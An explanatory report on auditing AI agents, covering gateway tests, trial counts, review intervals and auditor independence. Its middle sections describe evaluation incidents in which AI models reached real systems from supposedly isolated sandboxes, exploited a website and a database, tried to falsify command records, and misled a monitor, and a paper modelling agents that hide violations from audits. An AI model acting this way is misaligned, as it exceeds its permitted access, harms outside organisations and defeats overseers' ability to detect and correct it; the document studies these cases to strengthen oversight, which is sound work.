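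The policy owner, a partner at the firm, starts by turning P-7 into a limit on the gateway. The gateway may deliver an attachment from the emailing agent to an outside address only under an unexpired grant that names the recipient and every attachment and that a signed-in person has approved. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI systems as their operators have configured them, recommends limits like this, enforced by a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's output. For example, a server can reject refunds over a set amount whatever the model writes.

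The administrator then exports the gateway's rules, the agent's account permissions and the firewall's settings. These exports have to come from the running systems, because the firm's code repository shows only what somebody intended to install.

The reviewer compares the export with the limit and finds the rule requiring a grant, but also an exemption for press addresses. An administrator added the exemption in February for a newsletter and never removed it. The exemption explains how the agent's email reached a press address on 6 March without a grant. The reviewer also notes that the agent's account can email any outside domain, which P-7 allows but the agent's current task doesn't require.

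Next, the test engineer sets up a second gateway with the same software version and the exported rules. This gateway puts all mail in a local mailbox instead of delivering it, and the documents contain invented text. The reviewer writes down the expected results before the engineer starts.

| Attempt | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grant, correct recipient and file | Delivered | Delivered |
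| No grant | Refused | Refused |
| No grant, press address | Refused | Delivered |
| Grant for another recipient | Refused | Refused |
| File changed after approval | Refused | Refused |
| Expired grant | Refused | Refused |
| Grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf | Refused | Refused |
| Two attachments, only the first in the grant | Refused | Delivered |

The permitted attempt matters because a gateway that refused every email would pass all the other tests. The last attempt reveals that the software compares only the first attachment's hash with the grant. Nobody could have found this fault in the settings, which require the attachment's hash to match.

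The engineer submits these emails directly to the test gateway from a test copy of the agent's account, without asking the agent to write them. Srivastava's formula for expected loss shows why this is better than relying on ordinary tasks:

$$E[L] = P(F)\,P(H \mid F)\,E[S \mid H, F]$$

$F$ is a failure, $H$ is harm that follows from it despite the controls, and $S$ is the severity of the harm. In the example, $F$ is the agent trying to send an attachment without a grant, and the gateway is meant to reduce $P(H \mid F)$. If the agent tries this once in 1,000 tasks, 3,000 ordinary tasks would test the gateway's refusal only about three times. Each direct attempt tests it, but the firm still needs runs with the agent itself to estimate $P(F)$. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the overall method leads to better decisions.

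A test copy may also differ from the live system in ways nobody noticed, so the engineer gets the IT department's agreement to run one test on the live gateway. The engineer tries to send a blank attachment without a grant to a mailbox the firm owns at an outside provider, and the gateway blocks it.

To check whether the firm kept the rule, the reviewer matches every delivery in March with a grant and reads the gateway's change history, which shows the rules in force on each day. The email of 6 March is the only violation. Eleven other emails had more than one attachment, but each email's grant covered all its attachments. The firm therefore kept the rule for multiple attachments throughout March, even though nothing enforced it.

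The register of exceptions lists the press email as a violation, the attachment fault as a control failure without a known violation, and the broad permission as a question for the policy owner. Each entry gives the evidence, the dates affected, an owner and a deadline. If the firm accepts an exception for now, the entry also needs the name of the person who accepted it and an expiry date.

The administrator then deletes the exemption and installs corrected gateway software. A colleague repeats all eight attempts, including those that passed before, because a repair can break something else. After the update goes live, the reviewer exports the settings again and compares them with the tested copy. The signed statement lists the versions, tests, results and open exceptions. It can include the fact that the gateway passed every test in April, but the claim about March remains contradicted.

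### Finding excess permissions in a configuration

The reviewer had to know something about the agent's task to decide that access to every domain was too much. A company with hundreds of agents would like software to make that judgement. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software can do this, using the 1,187 configurations described earlier. Each method tested has to find the declared capabilities that an agent's task or role doesn't require.

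The rule-based scanner's overall F1 score was 0.654, only slightly above what flagging everything would score. It caught 91% of the excess capabilities, and the scores imply that about 51% of its alarms were correct, compared with 43% if everything is flagged. A language model that took no part in labelling the data scored 0.695. On the 1,182 configurations that both judged, the model scored 0.048 higher than the scanner (95% interval 0.021 to 0.074).

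How much a result means depends on how the researchers labelled each source.

| Source | How the researchers decided what was excess | Comparison with flagging everything | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, a security benchmark | They relabelled tool lists that always begin with the tool the user needs | Better: the language model scores 0.990 | It reflects the order of the lists |
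| Synthetic configurations | They added unnecessary permissions themselves | Better: the language model scores 0.972 | It reflects how they built the data |
| SWE-agent | They counted any capability that one recorded run didn't use | The best method only equals it | An agent may need a capability that it didn't use in that run |
| MCP servers, which connect tools to agents | Two other language models had to agree | Better | The lead depends on one large server |
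| CrewAI, a framework for agents | Two other language models had to agree | Better | The lead survives checks on the data, but the labels are less certain |
| n8n, a workflow tool | Two other language models had to agree | Better | The lead survives checks on the data, but the labels are less certain |

The held-out model scored between 0.362 and 0.744 on the three sources that other language models labelled. Only the CrewAI and n8n results are reasonable evidence about the methods themselves, and the models' labels agreed less on those two sources than on MCP servers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people should check some of these labels.

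A scanner can therefore give the firm's reviewer a list of permissions to question, but a clean scan doesn't show that an agent has only the permissions it needs. It is better to check each result after the scan, as *SkillScope* (2026) does for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. Its first stage found possible excess privilege in 8,328 of 68,312 skills, and its validation stage confirmed 6,590, or about 10% of all the skills scanned. Without validation, about a fifth of the flagged skills would have been false alarms.

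*CatchBench* also tests whether language models can find the mistaken step that caused a run to fail, which would help a reviewer explain an exception. On 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 picked the right step 45% of the time, against 12% for a random choice. In separate repeated runs, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%, so a reviewer who relied on either model's first answer would blame the wrong step about half the time.

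### How many trials a claim needs

A few well-chosen attempts can reveal a fault in the gateway, but they can't show that failures are rare. Suppose every trial has the same probability $p$ of failing, and the result of one trial doesn't affect another. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean trials to make this probability 5% or less:

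$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of 0.10, 28 trials are slightly too few, because $0.9^{28}$ is about 0.052. With 29 trials, the result is 0.047.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of clean trials needed. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the chance that the true rate is below the limit in a particular test. If the true rate were 0.10, a tester would still see 29 clean trials in a row about 5% of the time.

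Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 0.10 from 29 to 46. The tester has to choose the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will pass bad systems more often than the calculation allows. After a repair, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Even 2,995 clean trials can't support a claim about every email. If the true failure rate were 0.001, a month with 400 emails would have a 33% chance of at least one failure. The firm needs complete operating records to support such a claim.

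A sample from a larger log can miss rare violations just as easily as one from March's 400 emails. Suppose 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions broke a rule, and the reviewer picks 100 at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{9980}{100}}{\binom{10000}{100}} \approx 1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 0.18$$

The sample would need about 1,390 actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Samples are more useful for questions that a program can't settle, such as whether a summary discloses more than its reader should know.

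### Independent trials and representative tests

The trial calculation assumes independence, which is easy to lose when testing agents. Suppose the firm tests its agents on 30 documents, with 100 runs each, and sees no failures. That is 3,000 runs, apparently enough to rule out a rate of 0.001. But if an agent's success depends mainly on the document, the later runs on each document add very little. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

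$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per document and $\rho$ measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 3,000 runs are worth about 144 independent ones, which can rule out only a rate of about 0.02. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth 30. If there are no failures, the results themselves don't reveal $\rho$, so the firm should use many different documents instead of many repetitions.

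The right mix also depends on the component. The gateway should do the same thing every time it gets the same input with the same settings, so sending an identical email again is mostly wasted effort. An agent can take different steps from the same starting point, and Mirto and colleagues argue that its testers have to establish how much variation is acceptable. They add that an agent's behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and people's responses, which a fixed test setup doesn't reproduce.

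The tests also have to resemble the agent's real work. If all 2,995 test folders contain short, tidy documents, the result doesn't apply to a client's folder of scanned letters and long email threads. A reviewer could estimate a failure rate from a random sample of past requests and use a separate set of difficult cases to find faults. A failure rate calculated from both sets together wouldn't accurately describe either ordinary work or the difficult cases.

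Evaluators of AI models have the same problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is hard to learn much about how a model behaves outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results can vary for more reasons when moving from a model to a system and then to several agents. Some models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The firm can reduce that risk by using realistic names and requests, and direct tests of the gateway avoid it because they don't involve a model.

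### Isolated test environments that were online

Several AI companies discovered in 2026 that test environments they had treated as isolated were connected to the internet. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

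These evaluations ask a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about it until the July review. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed anything, so the lack of complaints hadn't shown that the environments were isolated.

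OpenAI gives a similar account of another Irregular test. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes OpenAI as saying the evaluations were "intended to be isolated from the internet". The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. OpenAI says the model didn't need a sophisticated escape because the connection was already open. Irregular had found no impact beyond that site's data, but its audit was still under way.

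Less is known about Meta's case. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name. Meta hasn't released a full account or confirmed a press report that the model also changed that company's internal environment. ComplexDiscovery (2026), which carries the same article, identifies Irregular as the operator of the environments in the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI cases. All three developers therefore depended on one supplier's settings, so their assurances based on those settings would not have been independent evidence.

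Irregular has published its own post-mortem. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company acknowledges that it unintentionally gave the models internet access, but argues that fully testing their cyber abilities requires it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in these evaluations.

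In all three cases, the environment was misconfigured, so trying to connect out from inside it before the first run would probably have revealed the problem. Anthropic's list of missed opportunities includes validating every internet path beforehand, monitoring the runs live, and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The prompt would have misled a reviewer because it described isolation that nobody had tested.

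A connection test wouldn't reveal misuse of access that was granted deliberately. ComplexDiscovery describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute switched on internet access and then recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. The institute reported that no model escaped its sandbox, but the agents exceeded their authority, and detecting that requires a record of their actions.

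### What the transcripts could establish

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. With six bad runs among 141,006, even a random 10% sample would miss all six about 53% of the time. In four of the six, the model attacked the same organisation in the same scenario, so the runs weren't independent trials of the models' behaviour.

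The July search was incomplete because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. The wider search is better evidence, but it still depends on what the first pass could recognise and on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models.

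Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. Based on the models' written reasoning, it had claimed that they attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. It later decided that the models' own statements did not support such strong claims. In follow-up questioning, for example, Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed this model's incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A reviewer should check a network log for connections to real systems rather than rely on the model's reasoning.

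A single run can also give the wrong impression of a model. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. They also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in the simulation, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

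Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor the run, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted scope. Prompts should contain an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" rather than a statement that there is no access. Evaluators should also confirm that the task is possible, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. The firm could test for this by giving the emailing agent an urgent request when nobody is available to approve it.

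The same approach would work for the reading agent's sandbox. Each time the sandbox starts, a short program could try to connect to a server the firm owns outside its network. A second machine that is allowed online should make the same attempt, because if the server is down, the sandbox's attempt will fail even if the sandbox has internet access.

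## How often to review, and when evidence goes out of date

After the April repair, the mail gateway refused every forbidden email in the test, and the firm has a signed statement of the results. By September, the vendor may have replaced the model and an administrator may have added another exemption, so a client who reads the statement then needs to know which of the April results still apply.

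### Evidence about a date and evidence about a period

A Type 1 SOC 2 report, such as METR's, covers a single date, while a Type 2 report, such as Windsor's, covers a period. The firm's April review has both kinds of evidence, since the test emails show how the gateway worked on one day and the comparison of deliveries with grants covers all of March.

Evidence about a period is better for claims about what happened, but it arrives only after the period ends and doesn't cover later changes. For example, a Type 2 report on January to March doesn't cover a tool that the firm added in May.

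An audit finding doesn't become false with age, but it becomes weaker evidence about the current system. The Gulf News opinion article *As AI agents evolve, outdated risk assessments could give corporate boards false assurance* argues that an outdated pass can be more dangerous than a failure, because people investigate failures and stop thinking about passes. In its example, a company tests an agent that only recommends exceptions to purchasing rules, then later allows it to approve some of them itself. The article also cites a survey, commissioned by its author's side, in which only 34% of more than 800 risk and IT leaders said their organisations keep a formal inventory of AI models. Without an inventory, a company can't easily work out which old results still apply.

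### Changes that void a finding

Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the exact configuration tested, an expiry date, and a list of the components the result depends on. A change then voids only the evidence that depends on the changed component. The proposal is untested but easy to apply to the firm. If the vendor replaces the model in May, the April gateway tests remain valid, because the test engineer sent those emails straight to the gateway without using a model. Any estimate of how often the emailing agent *tries* to send without a grant becomes void. An update to the gateway's software would instead void the gateway tests and leave the estimate valid.

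| Change | A finding it can void | How the firm can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | How often the emailing agent attempts a forbidden email | The version identifier in each reply, and regular test requests |
| Prompt | Whether the reading agent ignores instructions hidden in documents | A hash of the standing instructions in the requests that the harness sends |
| Tool definition | Which actions an agent can request | A hash of the definitions each time the harness loads them, and a test call |
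| Credential | Which folders and addresses an agent can reach | A daily comparison of live permissions with the approved list |
| Data source | Failure rates measured on the old documents | The storage system's access log, compared with the inventory |
| Guardrail | Which emails the gateway refuses | A hash of the live rules, the software version, and a forbidden test email |
| Supplier | Which companies receive clients' text | Vendor notices, and new addresses in the firewall's log |

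Most of these checks compare the running system with an approved copy, so they don't depend on anyone filing a change request. Nobody filed one when the press exemption was removed. A hash of a tool's definition won't change if the company that runs the tool server rewrites only the code behind the tool. Only a test call has a chance of revealing that.

The list of dependencies can also be wrong. If the authorization server checks approvers against a staff directory that nobody listed, a change to the directory would leave the old finding marked as valid. That is a reason to give evidence an expiry date that applies even if nothing on its list has changed.

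### Silent model updates

The firm doesn't run the model, so a change of model is the hardest change on the list to detect. The firm can ask for a fixed version, if the vendor offers one, and log the model identifier returned with each reply. But the vendor sets that identifier, and could change the filters or other software around the model without updating the identifier.

Warnings that audit evidence goes out of date are common, but measurements are few. In Glinska's (2026) interview, *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules*, Gavin Aydelotte, a co-founder of SnowCrash Labs, says that models' behaviour can shift between versions without notice. He gives no figures, and his company sells tests for this problem. It also sells a router that moves traffic to another validated model when the first one performs badly. For an auditor, each switch is a model change, so a firm using the router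 would need current evidence about both models.

Research on the question is thin as well. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 about whether validation stays good over time, though only one person did the screening. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, two newer models acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, which suggests that the version can matter a lot. But those were openly different models, so the comparison gives no rate for unannounced changes.

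The firm can look for a silent update by testing the agents' behaviour. Suppose it draws 100 requests every Monday from a large stock of test cases, and the agents normally mishandle 5% of them. It raises an alarm if they mishandle 11 or more. Assuming the results are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% a week. If an update has raised the failure rate to 15%, the firm has a 90% chance of noticing on the first Monday. If the rate has only risen to 7%, the chance is about 9% a week, and the firm would take 11 weeks on average to notice. A weekly test of this size may therefore miss a small change for a whole quarter, and it can't detect a change in behaviour that the test cases don't cover.

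### How long a fault goes unnoticed

If reviews are 90 days apart and a fault appears at a random time, the next review is 45 days away on average. The emailing agent sends about 400 emails with attachments a month, so it would send roughly 580 in that time. With weekly reviews, the average wait is 3.5 days, during which it would send about 45.

The calculation assumes that the fault lasts until the next review and that the review is certain to find it. If each review has only a probability $d$ of finding the fault, independently of the others, the average wait for reviews $T$ days apart is

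$$T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $T = 90$ and $d = 0.5$, that is 135 days. A temporary fault may also disappear before the next review. An exemption that lasts nine days has a 10% chance of being in effect on the day of a quarterly review, so the reviewer has to read the gateway's change history as well as its current settings.

A second calculation concerns changes rather than faults. If material changes arrive independently at an average rate of one a month, the chance of at least one in a quarter is

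$$1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

On the same assumptions, the configuration the firm tests on the first day of the quarter stays in place for only about 29 days on average. After that, the firm is relying on test results from an older configuration.

The rate of one change a month is an assumption, which the firm should replace with a count from its own change history. The calculation also assumes that changes happen independently. If the firm made the same number of changes in batches of three, with one batch a quarter on average, the chance of any change in a quarter would fall to 63%. Most changes do no damage. If one in ten breaks a boundary, and changes happen independently at one a month, the chance of a new fault in a quarter is about 26%.

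### Calendar, triggered, random and continuous reviews

A review on a fixed schedule is easy to plan, and it makes somebody check parts of the system that nobody thinks have changed. But a problem that appears between reviews can go unnoticed until the next one. Everyone also knows the date in advance, so an administrator can remove a questionable exemption the day before and restore it the day after.

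A review triggered by a change happens with almost no delay, provided someone notices the change and classifies it as material. This works well for a new tool but badly for small exceptions that accumulate slowly, because each one looks too minor to justify a review.

Random reviews guard against people or agents who behave better when they expect an inspection. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding them to audits that start when a monitored measure crosses a threshold, because agents that coordinate against the rules could otherwise learn what triggers an audit. In such an audit, the reviewer might replay an episode under altered conditions or cut off part of the agents' communication to see whether the coordination continues. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes unpredictable re-audits for a similar reason.

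Completely random reviews, however, leave accidental faults in place for longer. If reviews are 90 days apart on average, the average time from a fault to the next review is 90 days, compared with 45 on a fixed 90-day schedule, because faults are more likely to fall in the long gaps. One review on a random day in each calendar quarter is a reasonable compromise, since nobody knows the date in advance and the average wait is about 53 days.

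Continuous checking suits rules that a program can apply, such as matching each delivery with a grant. Its limit is usually how many alerts people can investigate. Nian and colleagues' guard has a false alarm rate of 1.2%. At that rate, a system with 10,000 harmless calls a day would produce 120 false alarms, which would take ten hours to investigate at five minutes each. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm, and finds that partial investment can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When human reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as how much the monitoring detects.

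Rules written in plain language must be interpreted, and firms will be tempted to use another AI model to do it, which can be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which had left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR also had to worry about whether its AI tools were describing the agents' actions correctly. Firms will reserve reviews on that scale for serious incidents rather than run them every week.

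### When rare audits deter an agent

A standard economic argument for inspecting rarely is that a large enough penalty makes a violation unattractive even when the chance of getting caught is small. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask whether this works for an AI agent that can hide what it did. Their October 2026 working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, uses a mathematical model to predict how an agent would respond to incentives. They didn't measure how real agents respond to audits.

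In simplified notation, suppose an agent gains $g$ from a violation, compared with following the rules. Hiding the violation costs it $k$, and the evidence then survives with probability $q$. The provider audits with probability $p$ and imposes a sanction $S$ if it finds evidence. The agent has no reason to violate if, for every way of hiding open to it,

$$g - k - p\,q\,S \le 0 \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{g-k}{q\,S}$$

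In an invented example, the agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 100 if sanctioned. It can violate openly, which leaves all the evidence in place, or alter its records, which lowers its payoff by 4 but means the evidence survives only 10% of the time.

| Chance of an audit | Payoff from an open violation | Payoff from a hidden violation | What the agent does | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
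| 4% | 6 | 5.6 | Violates openly | 4% |
| 10% | 0 | 5 | Violates and hides it | 1% |
| 70% | −60 | −1 | Follows the rules | No violation to detect |

When the provider raises the audit rate from 4% to 10%, it catches fewer violations, because hiding them has become worthwhile for the agent. Someone who saw only the number of detected violations might think the agent had improved. Gans and Holden show that more auditing deters some agents but makes the remaining violators hide more, and that the share of them that gets caught can fall. The damage these violators do to others can also rise, because hiding a violation may involve tampering with someone else's system.

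With a sanction of 1,000, an audit rate of 6% would deter this agent. Sanctions on people are limited because a person can lose only so much and expects to be paid for taking risks. The company that trains an AI agent writes the agent's objective and can in principle set the sanction as high as it likes. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely by giving up 4, $q$ is zero and the hidden violation is worth 6 at any audit rate and any sanction. Deterrence in the model therefore depends on evidence surviving. If none does, the provider has to reduce the gain from violations or make concealment harder.

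For rare audits to work, the agent must also not know when one is coming. Suppose it can find out by giving up 2 units of payoff, and then violates only when there is no audit. Its average payoff is $10(1-p) - 2$, so the provider has to audit at least 80% of the time to deter it, however large the sanction.

Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI's grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them only that credit. An unauthorized attempt was therefore never worse for them than stopping. Some agents tried to falsify the record of their commands, but the evidence of the main violation survived. On this reading, the failures were a sanction that was too small and a grader that OpenAI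 had fixed in advance, which made the grader worth investigating for the agents. Giving credit for stopping would have reduced the temptation to make an unauthorized attempt.

The explanation fits the incident, but Gans and Holden wrote it afterwards, and one case isn't enough to test their model. The model depends on agents weighing sanctions as it describes, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. The document firm also rents its AI model, so it can't set the training objective. It can still keep the gateway's log out of the agents' reach and choose its audit dates at random after the emails have gone out.

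### Intervals in existing schemes

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorizing cloud services, has the shortest intervals of the schemes compared here. For its new 20x path, *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires providers to check their security indicators at least every seven days or every three days on machine-based resources, and at least every three months on everything else. A guide by the compliance company Bright Defense, *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*, ties the seven-day rule to low-impact systems, which implies that the three-day rule is for moderate ones. FedRAMP hasn't yet set an interval for high-impact systems.

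These rules were for a pilot. According to FedRAMP, the moderate pilot ended in March 2026 and informed its Consolidated Rules for 2026, so a provider should check the current text. The pilot rules also cover cloud services in general, and a service could meet them without anyone testing how an agent behaves.

AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard specifically for agents. Schellman, which audits against it, says agents' behaviour is tested quarterly. The certificate comes from a yearly audit, so a customer should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

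ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover a company's system for managing AI. The bodies that issue them have a separate standard, described in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, which includes rules on planning audits. Certificates for ISO management systems normally last three years, with a surveillance audit about once a year.

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes that a company make an attestation every month and record a hash of it on a public ledger. Usefully, the company would also have to do this after a material change to the model's version or provider, the list of permitted applications, or the logging. Hillier works for Certisyn, which is behind the draft, but submitted it to the IETF as an individual, so it has no formal standing. The draft expires in February 2027.

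| Scheme | What it checks | Interval | Average wait for a fault | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP 20x, machine checks | Cloud services | 7 or 3 days | 3.5 or 1.5 days | Pilot rules |
| FedRAMP 20x, other checks | Cloud services | 3 months | 45 days | Pilot rules |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's behaviour | 3 months | 45 days | In use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system | About a year | 6 months | In use |
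| Hillier's draft | A company's governance of AI | 1 month, and after listed changes | 15 days | Individual proposal |

These waiting times are right only if the next check finds the fault, which is much more likely for a wrong setting than for a subtle change in an agent's behaviour. An ISO surveillance audit might never examine the affected agent.

### Repeating the wrong test

A continuous check can also miss the same fault every time it runs. Before the April review, the gateway compared only the first attachment with the grant. Suppose the firm had already been running an automatic test every hour, with one attachment in each test email. The gateway would have passed all 8,760 tests in a year, even though it never checked any attachment after the first. In the formula for the average wait, $d$ is zero for this fault, so running the same test more often would not find it.

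Hillier's attestation has the same weakness. It must be deterministic, meaning that the same claims and evidence always give the same result, so an outsider can reproduce the result even if it is wrong.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on continuous checks alone, but it doesn't favour rare checks, since a quarterly test with one attachment would miss the fault too. Somebody has to review the tests as well as the system. FedRAMP requires independent assessors to do this by examining whether a provider's automated checks are effective and complete, and whether they cover every resource they should. The assessors may not rely on screenshots or exported settings as evidence, except to judge the process that produces them. If the checking process fails, the provider must treat the failure as a security vulnerability.

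For tests that AI models score, *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes having at least three models with different designs judge each audit. It also proposes auditing the judges periodically and replacing any that agree too closely with the rest. Some disagreement is a sign that the judges aren't all copies of one another. Using different judges wouldn't help with the gateway, because all three could still receive an email with one attachment.

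Srivastava's proposal includes independent tests of whether monitors work, and new test scenarios after each incident. The firm could do both with little effort. It kept the old gateway software, so once a quarter the test engineer could install it on the test gateway, without telling the people who run the hourly check, and see whether the check fails. If the check still passes, the firm should withdraw all its results on multiple attachments since the check last caught a planted fault.

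## Degrees of auditor independence

Suppose the document firm hires accountants to check its claim about the March emails. The accountants read the logs with their own AI agent, which uses the same model and connecting tools as the firm's agents, and they get the logs from the firm's IT department. Their agent may overlook whatever the firm's agents overlook, and the IT staff could have changed the logs before handing them over. The accountants would probably still qualify as independent under professional codes, which treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money.

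In a September 2026 paper, Ghanem and Al-Bander ask three questions: who controls and pays the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. They grade each answer from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Control: who runs or pays the auditor? | Components: what does the auditor share with the system? | Evidence: who could still falsify it unnoticed? |
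|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation, paid by the audited company | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only by writing a false record from the start |
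| 3 | A regulator, insurer or similar body appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and the data arrives by a separate route | Someone who compromises the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. The accountants get 2 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence, so their audit gets 0. The firm's own April review gets 1 for control and 1 for evidence. Components don't lower its grade because it used people and a matching program instead of an AI model, so it gets 1 overall. The in-house review therefore ranks higher under this scheme than the audit the firm paid outsiders to do.

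If a vendor won't disclose what its system contains, the components grade can't exceed 1. The evidence grade is that of the weakest record the conclusion depends on, so one unsigned export can lower it even when several other logs are well protected.

Existing rules mostly deal with control. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software defines an independent auditor only in terms of control. The UK government's September 2026 toolkit on AI risk recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they should be. The new control scale has no grade for an internal audit team that reports to the board instead of to management, even though companies set up that reporting line to make auditors more independent.

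### Correlated misses

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first one missed. Let $p_A$ be the chance that the audited system misses a fault, $p_B$ the chance that the auditor misses it, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both miss it is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

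The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss a fault. The second is the covariance, the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two independent reviewers both miss 1%, while two with a correlation of 0.44 both miss about 5%. Of 100 faults that got past the system, the independent auditor would miss 10 and the correlated one about 50.

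The formula for repeated test runs also works for a panel of $n$ reviewers. Their effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many reviewers join. At 0.44 the limit is about 2.3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred the figure of 0.44 from the finding that a panel of nine AI models counted as roughly two independent votes. Kohli (2026) had measured the panel's correlation directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes and, in the example above, a joint miss rate of 4.5%. The nine models came from seven developers. On the main dataset, they classified how one sentence related to another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

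The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on about 9% of items. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. People often disagree on the labelling tasks used here, so judges' errors could be more or less correlated in an audit.

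### Does another vendor's model help?

The components scale assumes that models from different vendors share fewer blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* supports this assumption by finding that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. But it also finds that errors are more correlated between more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* reports that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve.

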